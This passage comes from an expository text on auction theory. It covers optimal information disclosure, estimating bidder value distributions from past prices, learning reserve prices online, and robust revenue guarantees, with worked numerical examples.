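| 10 | 0.81 | 1.93 | 0.500 | 0.818 | 0.825 |

When F has jumps, the cutoff can fall inside a group of bidders with identical values, and the seller then has to split that group at random. Suppose three bidders each have value 0 or 1 with equal probability. The top three-quarters of ranks include every bidder with value 1, and each bidder with value 0 is included with probability 1/2. If the seller tells all the included bidders the same thing, they bid 2/3, and expected revenue is 0.5625. Revealing every value or none earns 0.5.

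### Why the cutoff does not depend on F

Suppose the seller lowers the cutoff slightly, from rank q to q − dq. Let Δ be the gap between the pool's average value and the value at the cutoff.

With probability S′(q)dq, the price-setter is one of the bidders who just joined the pool, and the price rises by Δ. With probability 1 − S(q), the price-setter was already in the pool, and the price falls by Δ·dq/(1 − q) because the newcomers' lower values reduce the pool's bid. The shape of F affects both changes only through Δ, which cancels when the two effects balance. For three bidders at rank 1/4, each effect equals 1.125Δ dq.

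The best reserve price depends on F but not on n, whereas the best disclosure rule depends only on n. To choose that rule, a seller therefore needs to know only how many bidders will come and how to rank their values. The revenue gain still depends on F. With three bidders, the cutoff is rank 1/4 for both uniform and exponential values, but revenue rises by 11% in the uniform case and by 34%, from 0.83 to 1.11, in the exponential case.

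The cutoff rises with n because the seller needs only enough competition near the top to push the price up to the winner's bid. A larger pool would lower that bid without adding much competition. Bergemann and colleagues calculate that the pool contains 2.25 bidders on average when there are three bidders in the auction, and that this average falls towards 1.79 as n grows. In very large auctions, the pool has exactly one member 30% of the time, and that member pays less than the pool's bid. The pool has three or more members 27% of the time, and in those cases a smaller pool with a higher average value would have earned the seller more.

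The best rule for bidders as a group does the opposite, revealing values above rank (n−2)/(n−1) and pooling the rest. With three bidders whose values are uniform, pooling the lower half raises the winner's average rent from 0.250 to 0.266 and lowers revenue from 0.500 to 0.469.

### Targeting and thin markets

Pooling has a counterpart in commodity trading, where buyers bid for a grade of wheat rather than a particular farmer's crop. Economists call this *conflation*, treating similar but distinct products as identical. In *Online Advertising*, Levin and Milgrom (2009) suggested that publishers might use it to make markets thicker, with more advertisers competing for each impression, or to reduce cherry-picking. Each detail that a publisher reveals about a visitor raises some advertisers' bids but drives others away. Under the rule for the second-price auction, a publisher should conflate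 an advertiser's best matches and sell its poorer matches separately.

On Microsoft's advertising exchange, bids by five large advertisers for the same slot on one publisher's site varied considerably over 50 auctions. Advertisers clearly distinguish between impressions, but this variation doesn't measure what the publisher would earn by giving advertisers less information.

Conflation helps a publisher most when few advertisers want any given visitor. Suppose there are a very large number of advertisers, of whom an average of one is interested in each impression, and an impression is worth 1 to each interested advertiser. If advertisers know when they are interested, the price is 1 when at least two are and 0 otherwise, so revenue averages 0.264. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2021), in *Selling Impressions*, show that the publisher should then mix in visitors who don't interest the advertiser,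 until an average of 1.79 advertisers bid on each impression. Each bids 0.56, and average revenue rises to 0.298. They compare this to *broad match*, a common practice in which search engines enter an advertiser in auctions for the exact words it chose and for loosely related searches.

The gain usually disappears with many bidders, as the last row of the table suggests. But it persists when values have heavy tails, because one advertiser may value a visitor far more than anyone else. For the Pareto distribution used earlier, under which the winner kept half of their value, the best rule raises revenue by about 21% for any number of bidders above a few dozen. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Arnosti, Beck and Milgrom arguing that a Pareto distribution fits advertisers' demand well.

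A publisher can apply the rule through automated bidding. Advertisers state which characteristics they want, and the publisher's software counts how many of them a visitor has. It bids according to the exact count up to a threshold and makes the same bid for every count above it. An advertiser who misstated its preferences would face the same distribution of bids, but the high bids would go to the wrong visitors, so it has no reason to lie. The visitors grouped together above the threshold differ by advertiser, since an excellent match for one may be a poor match for another.

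This works only if tastes differ, so that one advertiser's preferences reveal nothing about a visitor's value to another. If some visitors are worth more to everyone, withholding information from only some bidders can backfire. Arnosti, Beck and Milgrom (2016), in *Adverse Selection and Auction Design for Internet Display Advertising*, distinguish "performance" advertisers, who can measure the value of each impression, from "brand" advertisers, who cannot. Suppose that half of all visitors are worth 1 to both kinds and the rest are worth nothing. If neither advertiser could tell them apart, both would bid 0.5 and the publisher would earn 0.5 per visitor. If only the performance advertiser can, and the brand advertiser still bids 0.5, the performance advertiser wins every good visitor for 0.5 and the brand advertiser wins the worthless ones for nothing, so the publisher earns an average of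 0.25 per visitor.

### Bidders who can check for themselves

A buyer who gets only a vague description of a painting can pay for an appraisal. Tian (2026), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited*, adds this option to the model. After receiving the seller's signal, each bidder chooses a probability e of learning their exact value, at a cost of e²/100. Values lie between 0 and 1, so learning it for certain costs 1% of the highest possible value.

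With three bidders whose values are uniform, a bidder in a pool of width d and average value m gains m·d²·(3 − 2e)/12 on average from learning its exact value, where e is the probability that each rival in the pool checks its own value. With the cutoff at 1/4, this gain is 0.088 if nobody else checks and 0.029 if everybody does. The marginal cost of checking never exceeds 0.02, so everyone checks for certain. All bidders then know their values, and revenue returns to 0.500.

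Narrower pools give bidders less reason to check, because the benefit shrinks with d². The best rule with a single pool at the top starts the pool at about 0.66 and earns just under 0.503. Tian then constructs a rule with two pools:

- The seller reveals values below 0.44.
- Bidders between 0.44 and 0.75 learn only that they are in this range. They check with probability 0.48.
- Bidders above 0.75 learn only that. They check with probability 0.47.

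This rule earns 0.50348, while Tian proves that no rule with a single top pool earns more than 0.50293. The difference is about a tenth of one per cent of revenue, but it shows that "reveal low, pool high" is no longer optimal. The seller loses much more from cheap checking, which removes more than nine-tenths of the 0.053 gain that the best rule achieved when bidders could not check. Tian proves that an optimal rule exists but doesn't identify it, so some other rule may recover more of that gain.

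Tian also studies values that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. With two bidders and a checking cost of e²/200, a seller who tells the bidders nothing earns 0.2504, compared with 0.5 if they could not check their values. Telling them everything earns the seller 0.25, and giving them a signal that is right 98% of the time earns slightly more than either, 0.2525.

The examples with three and four bidders are weaker evidence against the 2022 rule. Checking is so expensive in them that it hardly happens, and the signals that beat full disclosure and full secrecy are nearly the 2022 rule with the random split described above. With five or more bidders, Tian finds that full disclosure is best. But the 2022 cutoff is then above rank 1/2, so the pool contains only bidders with value 1, who learn their values anyway.

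### Bidders who already know something

Bidders may also already have information that the seller can't take away. In *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion*, Sorokin (2026) considers bidders who each know which of several intervals contains their value. The seller can still choose any distribution of bids that is at least as spread out as the bids they would make from that knowledge alone, and no more spread out than the values themselves.

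S changes from convex to concave at rank (n−2)/(n−1), so the seller now fully reveals values in intervals below this rank and adds no information in intervals above it. In the interval that contains this rank, the seller reveals the lower values and pools the upper ones.

Suppose three bidders each know only whether their value is in the top quarter. The seller should reveal values up to rank 3/8, pool those between 3/8 and 3/4, and tell the top quarter nothing more. With uniform values, this earns 0.509. Because the highest bidders already know they are in the top quarter, the seller can't pool them with middling bidders, and so loses more than four-fifths of the gain from disclosure.

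If bidders start with information that doesn't place their values in separate intervals, some distributions of bids can be unachievable even though they are more spread out than the bidders' initial expectations and less spread out than their values. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1, and bidders have taken a test that gives "low" for all values below 0.4, "high" for all values above 0.6, and either result with equal probability in between. Bidders with a "low" result expect a value of 0.26, and those with a "high" result expect 0.74. No further information can lead them to bid 0.25 and 0.75, each half the time. A bidder with a "low" result knows that their value is at most 0.6, so they would never bid 0.75. All the bidders with that result would have to bid 0.25, but their bids must average 0.26.

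Sorokin proves that, when F has a positive density, such unreachable distributions exist for every kind of prior knowledge except intervals. For kinds other than intervals, the calculation gives only an upper limit on revenue, unless the seller can show that the calculated bids are achievable.

### Choosing the auction as well

So far, the seller has used the second-price rule without a reserve. Adding a reserve gives the seller a second reason to pool bidders. Those with values slightly below the reserve would not buy, but if the seller pools them with some bidders above it so that the pool's average value equals the reserve, all of them will be willing to pay it.

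With two uniform bidders, for example, the seller can set a reserve of 2/3 and tell each bidder only whether their value is above 1/3. Bidders above 1/3 then have an expected value of 2/3 and are willing to pay that. The probability that at least one bidder is above 1/3 is 8/9, so expected revenue is 0.593. If the bidders knew their exact values, the same reserve would bring in 0.383, and Myerson's optimal auction would bring in 0.417.

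In their 2026 survey, Bergemann and colleagues let the seller choose both the information and the selling rules, and prove that the best combination never reveals exact values over any range. To see why, suppose the seller reveals them over a short range of ranks of width δ, then pools that range instead. The item now sometimes goes to the wrong bidder within the range, but the bidders there are almost alike, so the expected loss is of order δ³. Pooling also lets the seller charge for entry to the pool at its average value instead of its lowest value, which raises the payments of everyone ranked above it. That gain is of order δ², so it outweighs the loss when δ is small.

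The gain depends on the seller being able to change what bidders pay. Under the second-price rule, a bidder just above the pool who beats a rival inside it pays only the pool's average value. The seller loses about as much there as she gains on entry to the pool, so the 2022 rule could leave low values revealed.

For five bidders with F(x) = x^(1/4), which makes most values small, the seller's best combination is to sort bidders into two groups, split at about rank 0.74, and offer the item to the upper group at about 0.60. This earns 0.47, compared with 0.32 from the optimal auction with informed bidders.

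These figures assume that the seller treats all bidders alike. Bergemann and Martin Pesendorfer found earlier that a seller who chooses both the information and the auction does better by treating them unequally. With two uniform bidders, the seller could tell Ann only whether her value is above 1/2 and offer her the item at 0.75, her average value if it is above 1/2. If she declines, the seller offers it at 0.50 to Ben, who knows nothing about his own value and is just willing to accept. Average revenue is then 0.625, or 94% of the item's average value to the bidder who values it more.

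## What past prices reveal about bidders

The best reserve price and Myerson's optimal auction both depend on F, which no seller observes directly. Sellers usually have a record of past prices instead. Tang and Wang note that advertising exchanges and procurement platforms often disclose only the winning price, and that usually no one records the prices at which losing bidders drop out of an ascending auction. Under the standing assumptions, each price is a draw from G2, and G2 determines F, so a seller can estimate F from past prices. But the calculation magnifies small errors, and the estimate can be badly wrong if the bidders' values were not independent.

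### Working backwards from a sample

To apply the theorem of Athey and Haile to real records, the seller estimates G2(x) as the share of past prices at or below x, then inverts the formula for G2 as before. If 337 of 1,000 auctions with five bidders ended at or below 60, she solves 5q⁴ − 4q⁵ = 0.337 by trial and error and gets q ≈ 0.60, so about 60% of bidders have values of 60 or less.

Dividing a small error in G2 by the slope, n(n−1)·q^(n−2)·(1 − q), gives the approximate error in F, and this slope falls to zero at q = 1. With two bidders, if 99% of prices are at or below some amount, F there is 0.90. If a clerk misrecords one price in a hundred and the share appears to be 98% or 100%, the estimate becomes 0.86 or 1. At the median price, the same mistake moves the estimate by less than one percentage point. Estimates near the top are more sensitive to such mistakes because a very high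 price requires two very high values in the same auction, which is rare even when one such value is fairly common.

With three or more bidders, the slope is also zero at the bottom of the value distribution, because a low value rarely sets the price. This table shows which bidders a seller can learn about from prices.

| Number of bidders | Rank below which only 1% of prices fall | Rank above which only 1% of prices fall |
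|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

A seller with records of 100 ten-bidder auctions can learn about the lower half of bidders from only about one of the prices. *Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions* cites a result by Menzel and Morganti that estimation error can shrink as slowly as one over the nth root of the number of auctions, where n is the number of bidders. With ten bidders, halving the error could then take about 1,000 times as many auctions.

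Lower bids, if recorded, fill the gap at the bottom of the distribution. In the same paper's simulations of 2,000 auctions with ten bidders, bounds based only on the runner-up's bid contained the true F at 1.4% of the points in its lowest tenth. Adding the lower-ranked bids, wherever there were enough of them, raised that share to 100%. Auctions with few bidders also help, because low values set the price more often in them.

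For a seller who only wants to set a reserve, errors in the estimated distribution of low values matter less than they seem to. Revenue at a given reserve depends on G2 and on G1 = F^n. A small error in G2 becomes an error in G1 that is F/((n−1)(1 − F)) times as large. With ten bidders, this factor is 0.11 at the median value and 5.4 at the 98th percentile. The seller can therefore predict revenue quite well for a modest reserve but not for a very high one.

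### The same prices, opposite advice

In the earlier example of two-bidder auctions with prices spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(v) = 1 − √(1 − v) if the values are independent. A single bidder would accept a price of r with probability √(1 − r), so the best reserve maximises r√(1 − r). Setting the slope to zero gives 2(1 − r) = r, or r = 2/3.

With this reserve, the probability that neither bidder's value reaches it is (1 − √(1/3))² = 0.179. The item therefore sells with probability 0.821, and the reserve contributes 2/3 × 0.821 = 0.548 to average revenue. The excess of the second-highest value over the reserve adds an average of (1/3)²/2 = 0.056. The total is about 0.603, a fifth more than the 0.5 earned without a reserve.

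If the two bidders instead always share one uniform value, past prices have exactly the same distribution. But a reserve of 2/3, which was right for independent bidders, now blocks two-thirds of sales and never raises a price. Average revenue is the integral of x from 2/3 to 1, which is 5/18, or 0.278. That is 44% less than the seller would earn without a reserve, and she could not have detected the problem from a longer record of prices.

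Bidders might also share a value in a fraction s of auctions and have independent values in the rest. Prices are uniform in both kinds of auction, so they are uniform in any mixture, and expected revenue is the weighted average of the two cases. The reserve of 2/3 then earns 0.603 − 0.325s. This is more than the seller earns without a reserve only if s is below 0.32. When s is 0.3, the best reserve is about 0.49 and adds only 0.02 to revenue. Once s reaches one half, a reserve no longer raises revenue.

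The seller could find out whether values are independent or shared by trying the reserve. In 20 auctions she should expect about 16 sales if they are independent and about 7 if they are shared. She would gain about 2.1 in total from the trial in the first case and lose about 4.4 in the second.

### Using changes in the number of bidders

Records from auctions of different sizes can sometimes settle the question without a trial. Athey and Haile point out that the i.i.d. model can be tested when the number of bidders varies, because prices from auctions of every size must imply the same F. In the example, adding a third independent bidder would raise the average price from 0.5 to 0.7, while adding a third bidder with the same shared value would leave it at 0.5. A seller who assumed independence in the shared case would estimate from two-bidder auctions that 29% of bidders have values below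 1/2, and from three-bidder auctions that 50% do. A similar test is possible with more than one bid from each auction.

A failed test tells the seller that her model is wrong but not what to charge. Aradillas-López and colleagues use variation in the number of bidders to put limits on profit when values may be correlated. The reason this can work is a counting relation. If the number of bidders varies for reasons unrelated to their values, a two-bidder auction is like a three-bidder auction that one person, picked at random, has missed. With probability 2/3, the highest value is still there. Otherwise the second-highest value takes its place. So

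G1 with two bidders = (2/3)·(G1 with three) + (1/3)·(G2 with three)

The seller knows the last term from prices in three-bidder auctions. She can replace G1 for three bidders in the same way, using prices from four-bidder auctions, and so on up to the largest auctions on record. For those auctions G1 remains unknown, but it must lie between 0 and G2, and its weight in the sum has become small. The results below apply this to a reserve of 2/3 in the example's two-bidder auctions, where the seller earns 0.5 without a reserve.

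| Auctions on record | Possible revenue, data from independent values | Possible revenue, data from a shared value |
|---|---|---|
| Two bidders only | 0.278 to 0.722 | 0.278 to 0.722 |
| Two and three bidders | 0.466 to 0.637 | 0.278 to 0.574 |
| Two to five bidders | 0.579 to 0.607 | 0.278 to 0.456 |
| Two to ten bidders | 0.603 | 0.278 to 0.367 |

The seller knows from records of auctions with up to five bidders that the reserve makes money in the first case and loses money in the second, without assuming anything about how bidders' values are related. The relation between auctions of different sizes fails if better lots attract more bidders, because two-bidder auctions then sell worse lots, and their bidders are not a random subset of those in a larger auction.

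### Using more than the price

The seller in a sealed second-price auction also sees the winner's bid. Revenue at any reserve depends only on the top two values, so she can calculate what her past auctions would have earned at a different reserve without estimating F. Suppose the top two bids were 100 and 70 in one auction, 60 and 55 in a second, and 90 and 40 in a third. Without a reserve she earned 165. A reserve of 60 would have earned 70 + 60 + 60 = 190, and a reserve of 80 would have earned 80 + 0 + 80 = 160.

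Replaying past auctions requires truthful bids, but bidders' values need not be independent and the number of bidders need not be known. If the bidders in each auction shared one value, the top two bids would be equal, and a reserve would only lose sales in the replay. The main danger is a small sample. Each auction's revenue rises with the reserve up to the winner's bid and then drops to zero, so the best reserve in the replay always equals some past winner's bid. In the example, a reserve of 61 would have earned 131, not 190. A seller should expect to earn less from future auctions than the best reserve earned in the replay.

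In an ascending auction the winner never reveals their limit, so the seller needs other information. Bidders' limits are often correlated because some lots are better than others. Athey and Haile show that if the records list the relevant characteristics, such as the species and volume of timber, then prices and characteristics together determine F for each kind of lot.

They also prove a stronger result for records that describe the bidders, such as each sawmill's distance from the timber. The price and these descriptions together determine the whole joint distribution of values, no matter how correlated the bidders' individual tastes are, as long as those tastes are unrelated to the descriptions. In effect, the analyst observes how prices change as one bidder after another moves further away. The proof requires the descriptions to shift every bidder's value over an unlimited range, which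 real records can only approximate.

Luo, Sang and Xiao (2022) show that three consecutive bids from each auction are enough to separate a lot's quality from the bidders' own tastes when the records omit what makes the lot attractive. Part of the intuition is that, for lots of the same quality, ranked independent draws have a useful property: once we know the middle of three consecutive bids, the higher and lower ones are unrelated. Any link that remains between them must come from differences in quality. Applying their method to judicial auctions in China, they estimate that allowing for unrecorded quality when setting reserves brings substantial gains. Using the lot's appraised value as the reserve earns nearly the maximum.

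### When the recorded bids are not values

So far, each losing bid or price has equalled some bidder's value. In most ascending auctions, though, people call out bids when they like, and the price moves in jumps. Suppose Cleo opens at 20, Ben offers 50, Ann jumps to 75 and nobody answers. If Ben's value is 70, his last bid is 20 below it and the final price is 5 above it.

Haile and Tamer (2003), in *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*, assume only that bidders never bid more than the item is worth to them and never let a rival win at a price they would be willing to beat. The bids above then imply that Ann's value is at least 75, Ben's at least 50 and Cleo's at least 20, and that neither Ben nor Cleo values the painting at more than 75 plus the minimum increment. Over many auctions, these limits bound the distribution of each ranked value, and the inversion converts those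 bounds into upper and lower bounds on F. If the runner-up always bids their full value and the winner pays exactly that amount, the upper and lower bounds are equal.

To compare methods, Haile and Tamer simulated auctions with six bidders and bid increments of about 5%. An older method, which treats every losing bid as that bidder's value, got the distribution of values wrong over most of its range, even without jump bids. Without jump bids, direct inversion of the price worked well for values above the 30th percentile. It was weaker below that, as expected from the slope of the inversion, since only about 1% of six-bidder auctions end there. When bidders jumped a quarter of the time, the true distribution often lay outside the 90% confidence bands from direct inversion.

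Haile and Tamer's bounds on F were tight with 200 auctions, but their bounds on the best reserve were not. In one simulation the best reserve was 42.1, and on average the method placed it between 28.4 and 67.7. The curve r(1 − F(r)) is nearly flat around its peak, so a slight change in F can move the peak a long way. For example, suppose a seller knows that F(x) is within two percentage points of x, for values between 0 and 1. The peak must then be at least 0.240 high, and it could be at any reserve from 0.37 to 0.65. Because the curve is so flat, choosing the wrong reserve in this range loses the seller little revenue. If F(x) is exactly x and there are two bidders, the two extreme reserves earn 0.402 and 0.389, compared with 0.417 at the best reserve.

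The estimate of the best reserve can still be right if the past auctions already had a reserve. The records then cover only bidders with values above the old reserve. For these bidders 1 − F is larger by a constant factor, so r(1 − F(r)) still peaks at the same r, as long as the old reserve was no higher than the best one. If it was higher, Haile and Tamer show that the estimate equals the old reserve, so a seller who gets that result should suspect that the old reserve was too high.

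They applied their method to Forest Service timber sales in Washington and Oregon between 1982 and 1990. Half of these sales brought in more than $55,000, and the top two bids were typically only a few hundred dollars apart, so the bounds on F were tight. The agency's reserve averaged about $54 per thousand board feet. They estimated that the best reserve was higher, even if standing timber was worth nothing to the agency.

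The gain from a higher reserve depends mostly on what an unsold tract is worth. If it is worth $20 per thousand board feet, a reserve of $86 would change profit by between −$3 and +$7. If it is worth $80, a reserve of $112 would add $7 to $15, but 28% to 46% of tracts would go unsold, and the agency's policy was to sell at least 85% of the timber it offered. These figures assume that bidders' values are independent given a tract's recorded features. Aradillas-López and colleagues found correlation in Forest Service sales, which would make a high reserve less attractive.

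### When bidders can wait for the next sale

Haile and Tamer's second assumption fails when similar items are sold one after another. Suppose the seller will next offer a smaller painting that each bidder values at 60% of the first, so it is worth 42 to Ben and 24 to Cleo. If Ann wins the first painting and leaves, Ben can expect to buy the second for about 24 and gain 18. He should therefore stop bidding on the first at 70 − 18 = 52, though he would bid up to 70 if there were no second sale. An analyst relying on the assumption would conclude that Ben's value is at most about 52.

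The 2026 paper on sequential English auctions replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that a bidder who lets a rival win expects to gain at least as much from waiting as from outbidding the rival. Ben's gain from the second painting can't exceed its full value to him, which is 0.6v. Since he let Ann win at 52, v − 52 is at most 0.6v, so v is at most 130. This limit is loose but correct, and it tightens as the next item becomes less attractive. In the paper's simulations, applying Haile and Tamer's bounds to each sale separately gave a lower bound on F that was above the upper bound over much of the range.

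The paper studies two car markets, one of which is a wholesale auction house in Suwon, South Korea, where dealers bid on a median of 733 cars per auction day. Within five categories of vehicle, the bounds on F were on average 3 to 11 percentage points apart. The estimates imply that the option to wait lowers the price in the first of two consecutive auctions by about 8–11%. A seller who ignored this effect would therefore underestimate what dealers are willing to pay.

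The second market is Cars and Bids, a US website where enthusiasts buy cars in week-long auctions. The study covers 10,811 of its auctions. When every bidder was counted, the median auction had 14 and the bounds were 12 to 18 points apart, but they contradicted bidders' own highest bids. Counting only people who had bid more than half the winning price lowered the median to 8 and removed nearly all the contradictions, but widened the gap between the bounds to between 15 and 29 points. The same prices imply higher values when fewer people compete, so counting casual bidders makes serious buyers' values look lower than they are.

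### Learning a reserve while selling

An online exchange can adjust its reserve after every auction without waiting for a complete record. Researchers judge a seller who does this by her *regret*, the total revenue she loses compared with a seller who knew F and used the best reserve from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of auctions T, the average loss per auction shrinks towards zero.

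If bidders are truthful, a natural benchmark for the seller's total loss over T auctions, compared with using the best reserve throughout, is √T. After t auctions, the seller's estimate of what each reserve would earn is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√t, so the reserve that looks best earns less than the true best by about that much at most. If the loss in auction t were exactly 1/√t, the total would be about 2√T. That is 200 units over 10,000 auctions, or 0.02 per auction, and 2,000 units over a million auctions, or 0.002 per auction.

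This reasoning assumes the seller can work out what other reserves would have earned, but her own reserve hides some of the evidence. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Mansour studied this problem for a seller who sees only her revenue from each auction and faces bids from a fixed, unknown distribution. Golrezaei and colleagues describe this work as related to their own but simpler, since a single reserve is best throughout and the seller only has to find it.

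By inverting G2, a seller can estimate the revenue from reserves higher than the current one. If the current reserve is 0.3, the payments above 0.3 show her G2 over that range. From G2 she can calculate F and G1, and so the revenue from any reserve above 0.3. She learns nothing about lower reserves, because she cannot tell whether the top bid on an unsold item was 0.29 or 0. It therefore makes sense to start low and raise the reserve only once she has enough evidence to rule out the lowest candidates. Except near the top of the distribution, where inversion magnifies errors, these estimates improve at the rate 1/√t, so regret of order √T remains possible.

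Golrezaei and colleagues consider items that differ, such as advertising slots shown to different visitors. Each bidder's value is a common amount that depends on the item's features, plus a personal term drawn from an unknown distribution, so the best reserve varies from item to item. The seller sees all the bids. She estimates the effect of the features by ordinary regression, then estimates the distributions of the highest and second-highest personal terms, which are all she needs to calculate a reserve. Regret again grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the number of features.

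### Bidders who foresee the next reserve

Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in a single second-price auction, but not in a series from which the seller learns. Suppose Ann buys an advertising slot every day and values each at 80. The reserve is 50 and her rivals bid 40. She pays 50 whether she bids 80 or 55, so bidding 55 costs her nothing today. But a seller who sees her bid 80 will soon raise the reserve towards 80, while a seller who sees her bid 55 will not. When bidders lower their bids to keep the reserve down, the seller's data understate their values.

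Golrezaei and colleagues make this kind of shading costly. In occasional auctions, chosen at random, the seller admits only one randomly chosen bidder and draws the reserve at random from the whole range. If Ann is that bidder and the reserve is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, a bid of 55 loses her the slot whenever the reserve falls between 55 and her value of 80. This happens a quarter of the time and costs her 12.5 on average, so her expected loss is about 3.1. Shading by 5 instead of 25 would reduce her expected loss to 0.125, so large distortions cost much more than small ones.

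The seller also delays the reward for distorting bids by dividing time into phases of increasing length and setting reserves using only the bids from the previous phase. If Ann discounts the future by 1% per auction, a gain that arrives 500 auctions later is worth less than 1% as much to her today. Together, the two measures limit the number of auctions with heavily distorted bids to roughly the logarithm of the total number of auctions, and regret still grows as √T. The best earlier guarantee for this setting grew as T^(2/3). Over a million auctions, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, although the constants multiplying them also matter.

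In Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's method, as summarised by Golrezaei and colleagues, each bidder gets a personal reserve that depends only on the other bidders' past bids. Ann can't lower her own reserve by shading her bids, so bidding truthfully is an equilibrium. The method assumes that the hazard rate of the personal term never falls, an assumption that studies of online advertising have contradicted. It also requires enough similar bidders for one person's bids to be informative about another's value.

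Both the random exclusions and the delayed use of bids rely on bidders being less patient than the seller. Amin and colleagues showed in 2013 that if a single buyer values future gains as much as present ones, no pricing method can make the seller's regret grow more slowly than the number of auctions. Such a buyer can refuse good offers for as long as the seller is learning, then recover the loss through the low prices that follow.

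## What a seller can guarantee from past prices alone

As earlier examples showed, the same list of past prices can come from many groups of bidders, and the best auction for one group may do badly with another. For example, if past prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reserve price of 1 earns 1 every time when one bidder always values the item at 1, but nothing when the prices come from two independent bidders whose values follow the same distribution.

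A seller who can't tell which group she faces can compare auctions by their *revenue guarantee*, the lowest expected revenue over all the value distributions that fit what she knows. In the example, an auction with a reserve of 1 has a guarantee of zero. *Worst-case* or *robust* auction design is the search for the auction with the highest guarantee.

Proving that an auction has the highest guarantee usually takes two steps. The first is to show that it earns at least some amount R on every distribution that fits the seller's information. The second is to find one such distribution on which no auction earns more than R. Since the seller can't rule out that distribution, no auction can guarantee more than R.

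### Identical bidders are the worst case

Tang and Wang apply this approach to a seller who knows only the distribution of past prices, G2, and that bidders' values are independent. The bidders may differ from one another in any way.

In a second-price auction with reserve r, the seller's revenue is r(1 − G1(r)) plus the integral of 1 − G2 above r, as shown earlier. Past prices determine the integral, so revenue can differ between groups with the same prices only through G1(r), the chance that nobody reaches the reserve. The seller earns least from the group for which this chance is largest.

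Let x_1, ..., x_n be the chances that each bidder's value is below r, and let P be their product, which equals G1(r). The formula for unequal bidders gives

G2(r) = P·(1/x_1 + ... + 1/x_n) − (n−1)·P

The arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean. Applied to the reciprocals, this means that their sum is at least n/m, where m = P^(1/n) is the geometric mean of the x's. Therefore

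G2(r) ≥ n·m^(n−1) − (n−1)·m^n

The right-hand side rises with m, and it equals G2(r) when m is F(r), its value for identical bidders. So m is at most F(r), and P is at most F(r)^n. (If one of the x's is zero, P is zero and the bound holds.) At every reserve, therefore, identical bidders are the most likely to leave the item unsold among all groups of independent bidders that produce the same prices.

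In an earlier example, three bidders had values at or below some amount x with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which gave a 55% chance of a price at or below x. The probability that all three values are at or below x is 0.09. If three identical bidders produced the same price distribution, each would have a value at or below x with probability 0.533, and all three would with probability 0.152. A seller who sets her reserve just above x and assumes identical bidders therefore expects to sell 85% of the time, but she will sell 91% of the time.

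The expected revenue a seller can guarantee with any reserve is therefore what that reserve earns from identical bidders. The seller can work out F from G2 as if the bidders were identical, choose the best reserve for that F, and expect at least the predicted revenue even if the bidders differ. With uniform prices and two bidders, a reserve of 2/3 therefore guarantees the expected revenue of 0.603 found earlier. The same reserve earns 0.722 if one bidder always has the value 1.

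Whether a different auction format could guarantee more depends on F. If F is regular above the reserve (its virtual value never falls from the best reserve upwards), the second-price auction with that reserve is optimal for identical bidders, as noted earlier. Since the seller may be facing such bidders, no auction can guarantee more.

The condition seems mild. Uniformly distributed prices satisfy it for any number of bidders, although F itself is irregular with three or more bidders. Tang and Wang also checked examples of exponential, beta and truncated normal price distributions numerically, and all satisfied it.

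### When the number of bidders is unknown

A seller needs to know the number of bidders, n, to work out F, but not to obtain a guarantee. Adding a bidder whose value is always zero changes no price, so any group of n bidders consistent with the past prices can also be treated as a group of n + 1. The guarantee for a given reserve therefore cannot rise as n grows, and its limit holds for any number of bidders.

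The limit has a simple form. With very many bidders who each rarely reach r, the number who do reach it follows the Poisson distribution. If z is the chance that nobody does, then the average number is ln(1/z), and the chance of exactly one is z·ln(1/z). The price is below r when at most one bidder reaches r, so

G2(r) = z + z·ln(1/z)

When prices can equal r exactly, the left-hand side is the probability of a price strictly below r. The seller reads G2(r) from her records and solves for z. Her probability of selling is then at least 1 − z.

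The table applies this to two price records that both average 0.5. In one, the price is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the other it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| Number of bidders | Price 0 or 1: guarantee with r = 1 | Uniform prices: best reserve | Uniform prices: guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.914 | 0.667 | 0.603 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.617 | 0.571 |
| 5 | 0.848 | 0.578 | 0.552 |
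| 10 | 0.830 | 0.549 | 0.541 |
| Any number | 0.813 | 0.519 | 0.532 |

The figure of 0.813 is the same as in the earlier example of very many occasional bidders, but it is now guaranteed for any number of them. Uniform prices are weaker evidence that bidders often turn up alone, and the gain over an auction without a reserve is only 0.032.

The larger gain depends on knowing the high value exactly. If it were 0.99, a seller who set a reserve of 1 would never sell anything. A reserve of 0.95 gives up little and guarantees the seller at least 0.79 in either case.

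The same reasoning applies to a seller of K identical items who has records of the highest losing bid. Tang and Wang show that identical bidders are again the worst case for any reserve in a uniform-price sale.

### Where Myerson's auction promises too much

If F is not regular above the reserve, Myerson's optimal auction for identical bidders uses ironing, and its revenue may depend on more than the top two values. Suppose three bidders each have value 1 with probability 0.7 and value 2 otherwise. The price is 2 in 21.6% of auctions and 1 in the rest.

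If nobody has value 2, the optimal auction for this F sells to one of the three bidders at random for 1. If exactly one bidder has value 2, that bidder could pretend to have value 1, win a third of the time and pay 1, for an average gain of 1/3. The seller can therefore charge this bidder up to 1.67. If two or more bidders have value 2, the winner pays 2. Average revenue is 0.216 × 2 + 0.441 × 1.67 + 0.343 × 1 = 1.51, which matches the general formula, 2 − q².

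Suppose instead that one of the three always has value 0, and that each of the other two has value 2 with probability √0.216 = 0.465 and value 1 otherwise. The price is 2 when both are high, which happens 21.6% of the time, so past prices have the same distribution as before. But a lone high bidder who pretends to be low now ties with only one rival and wins half the time, so the seller can charge that bidder at most 1.50. Tang and Wang show that the optimal auction for these bidders earns 1 + √(1 − 3q² + 2q³), which is 1.465. Since the seller can't tell the two groups apart from past prices, no auction can guarantee the 1.51 that Myerson's auction earns from the first group.

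In this example, a second-price auction with a reserve of 2 guarantees 2 × (1 − 0.343) = 1.314. The highest guarantee lies between 1.314 and 1.465, but its exact value is unknown.

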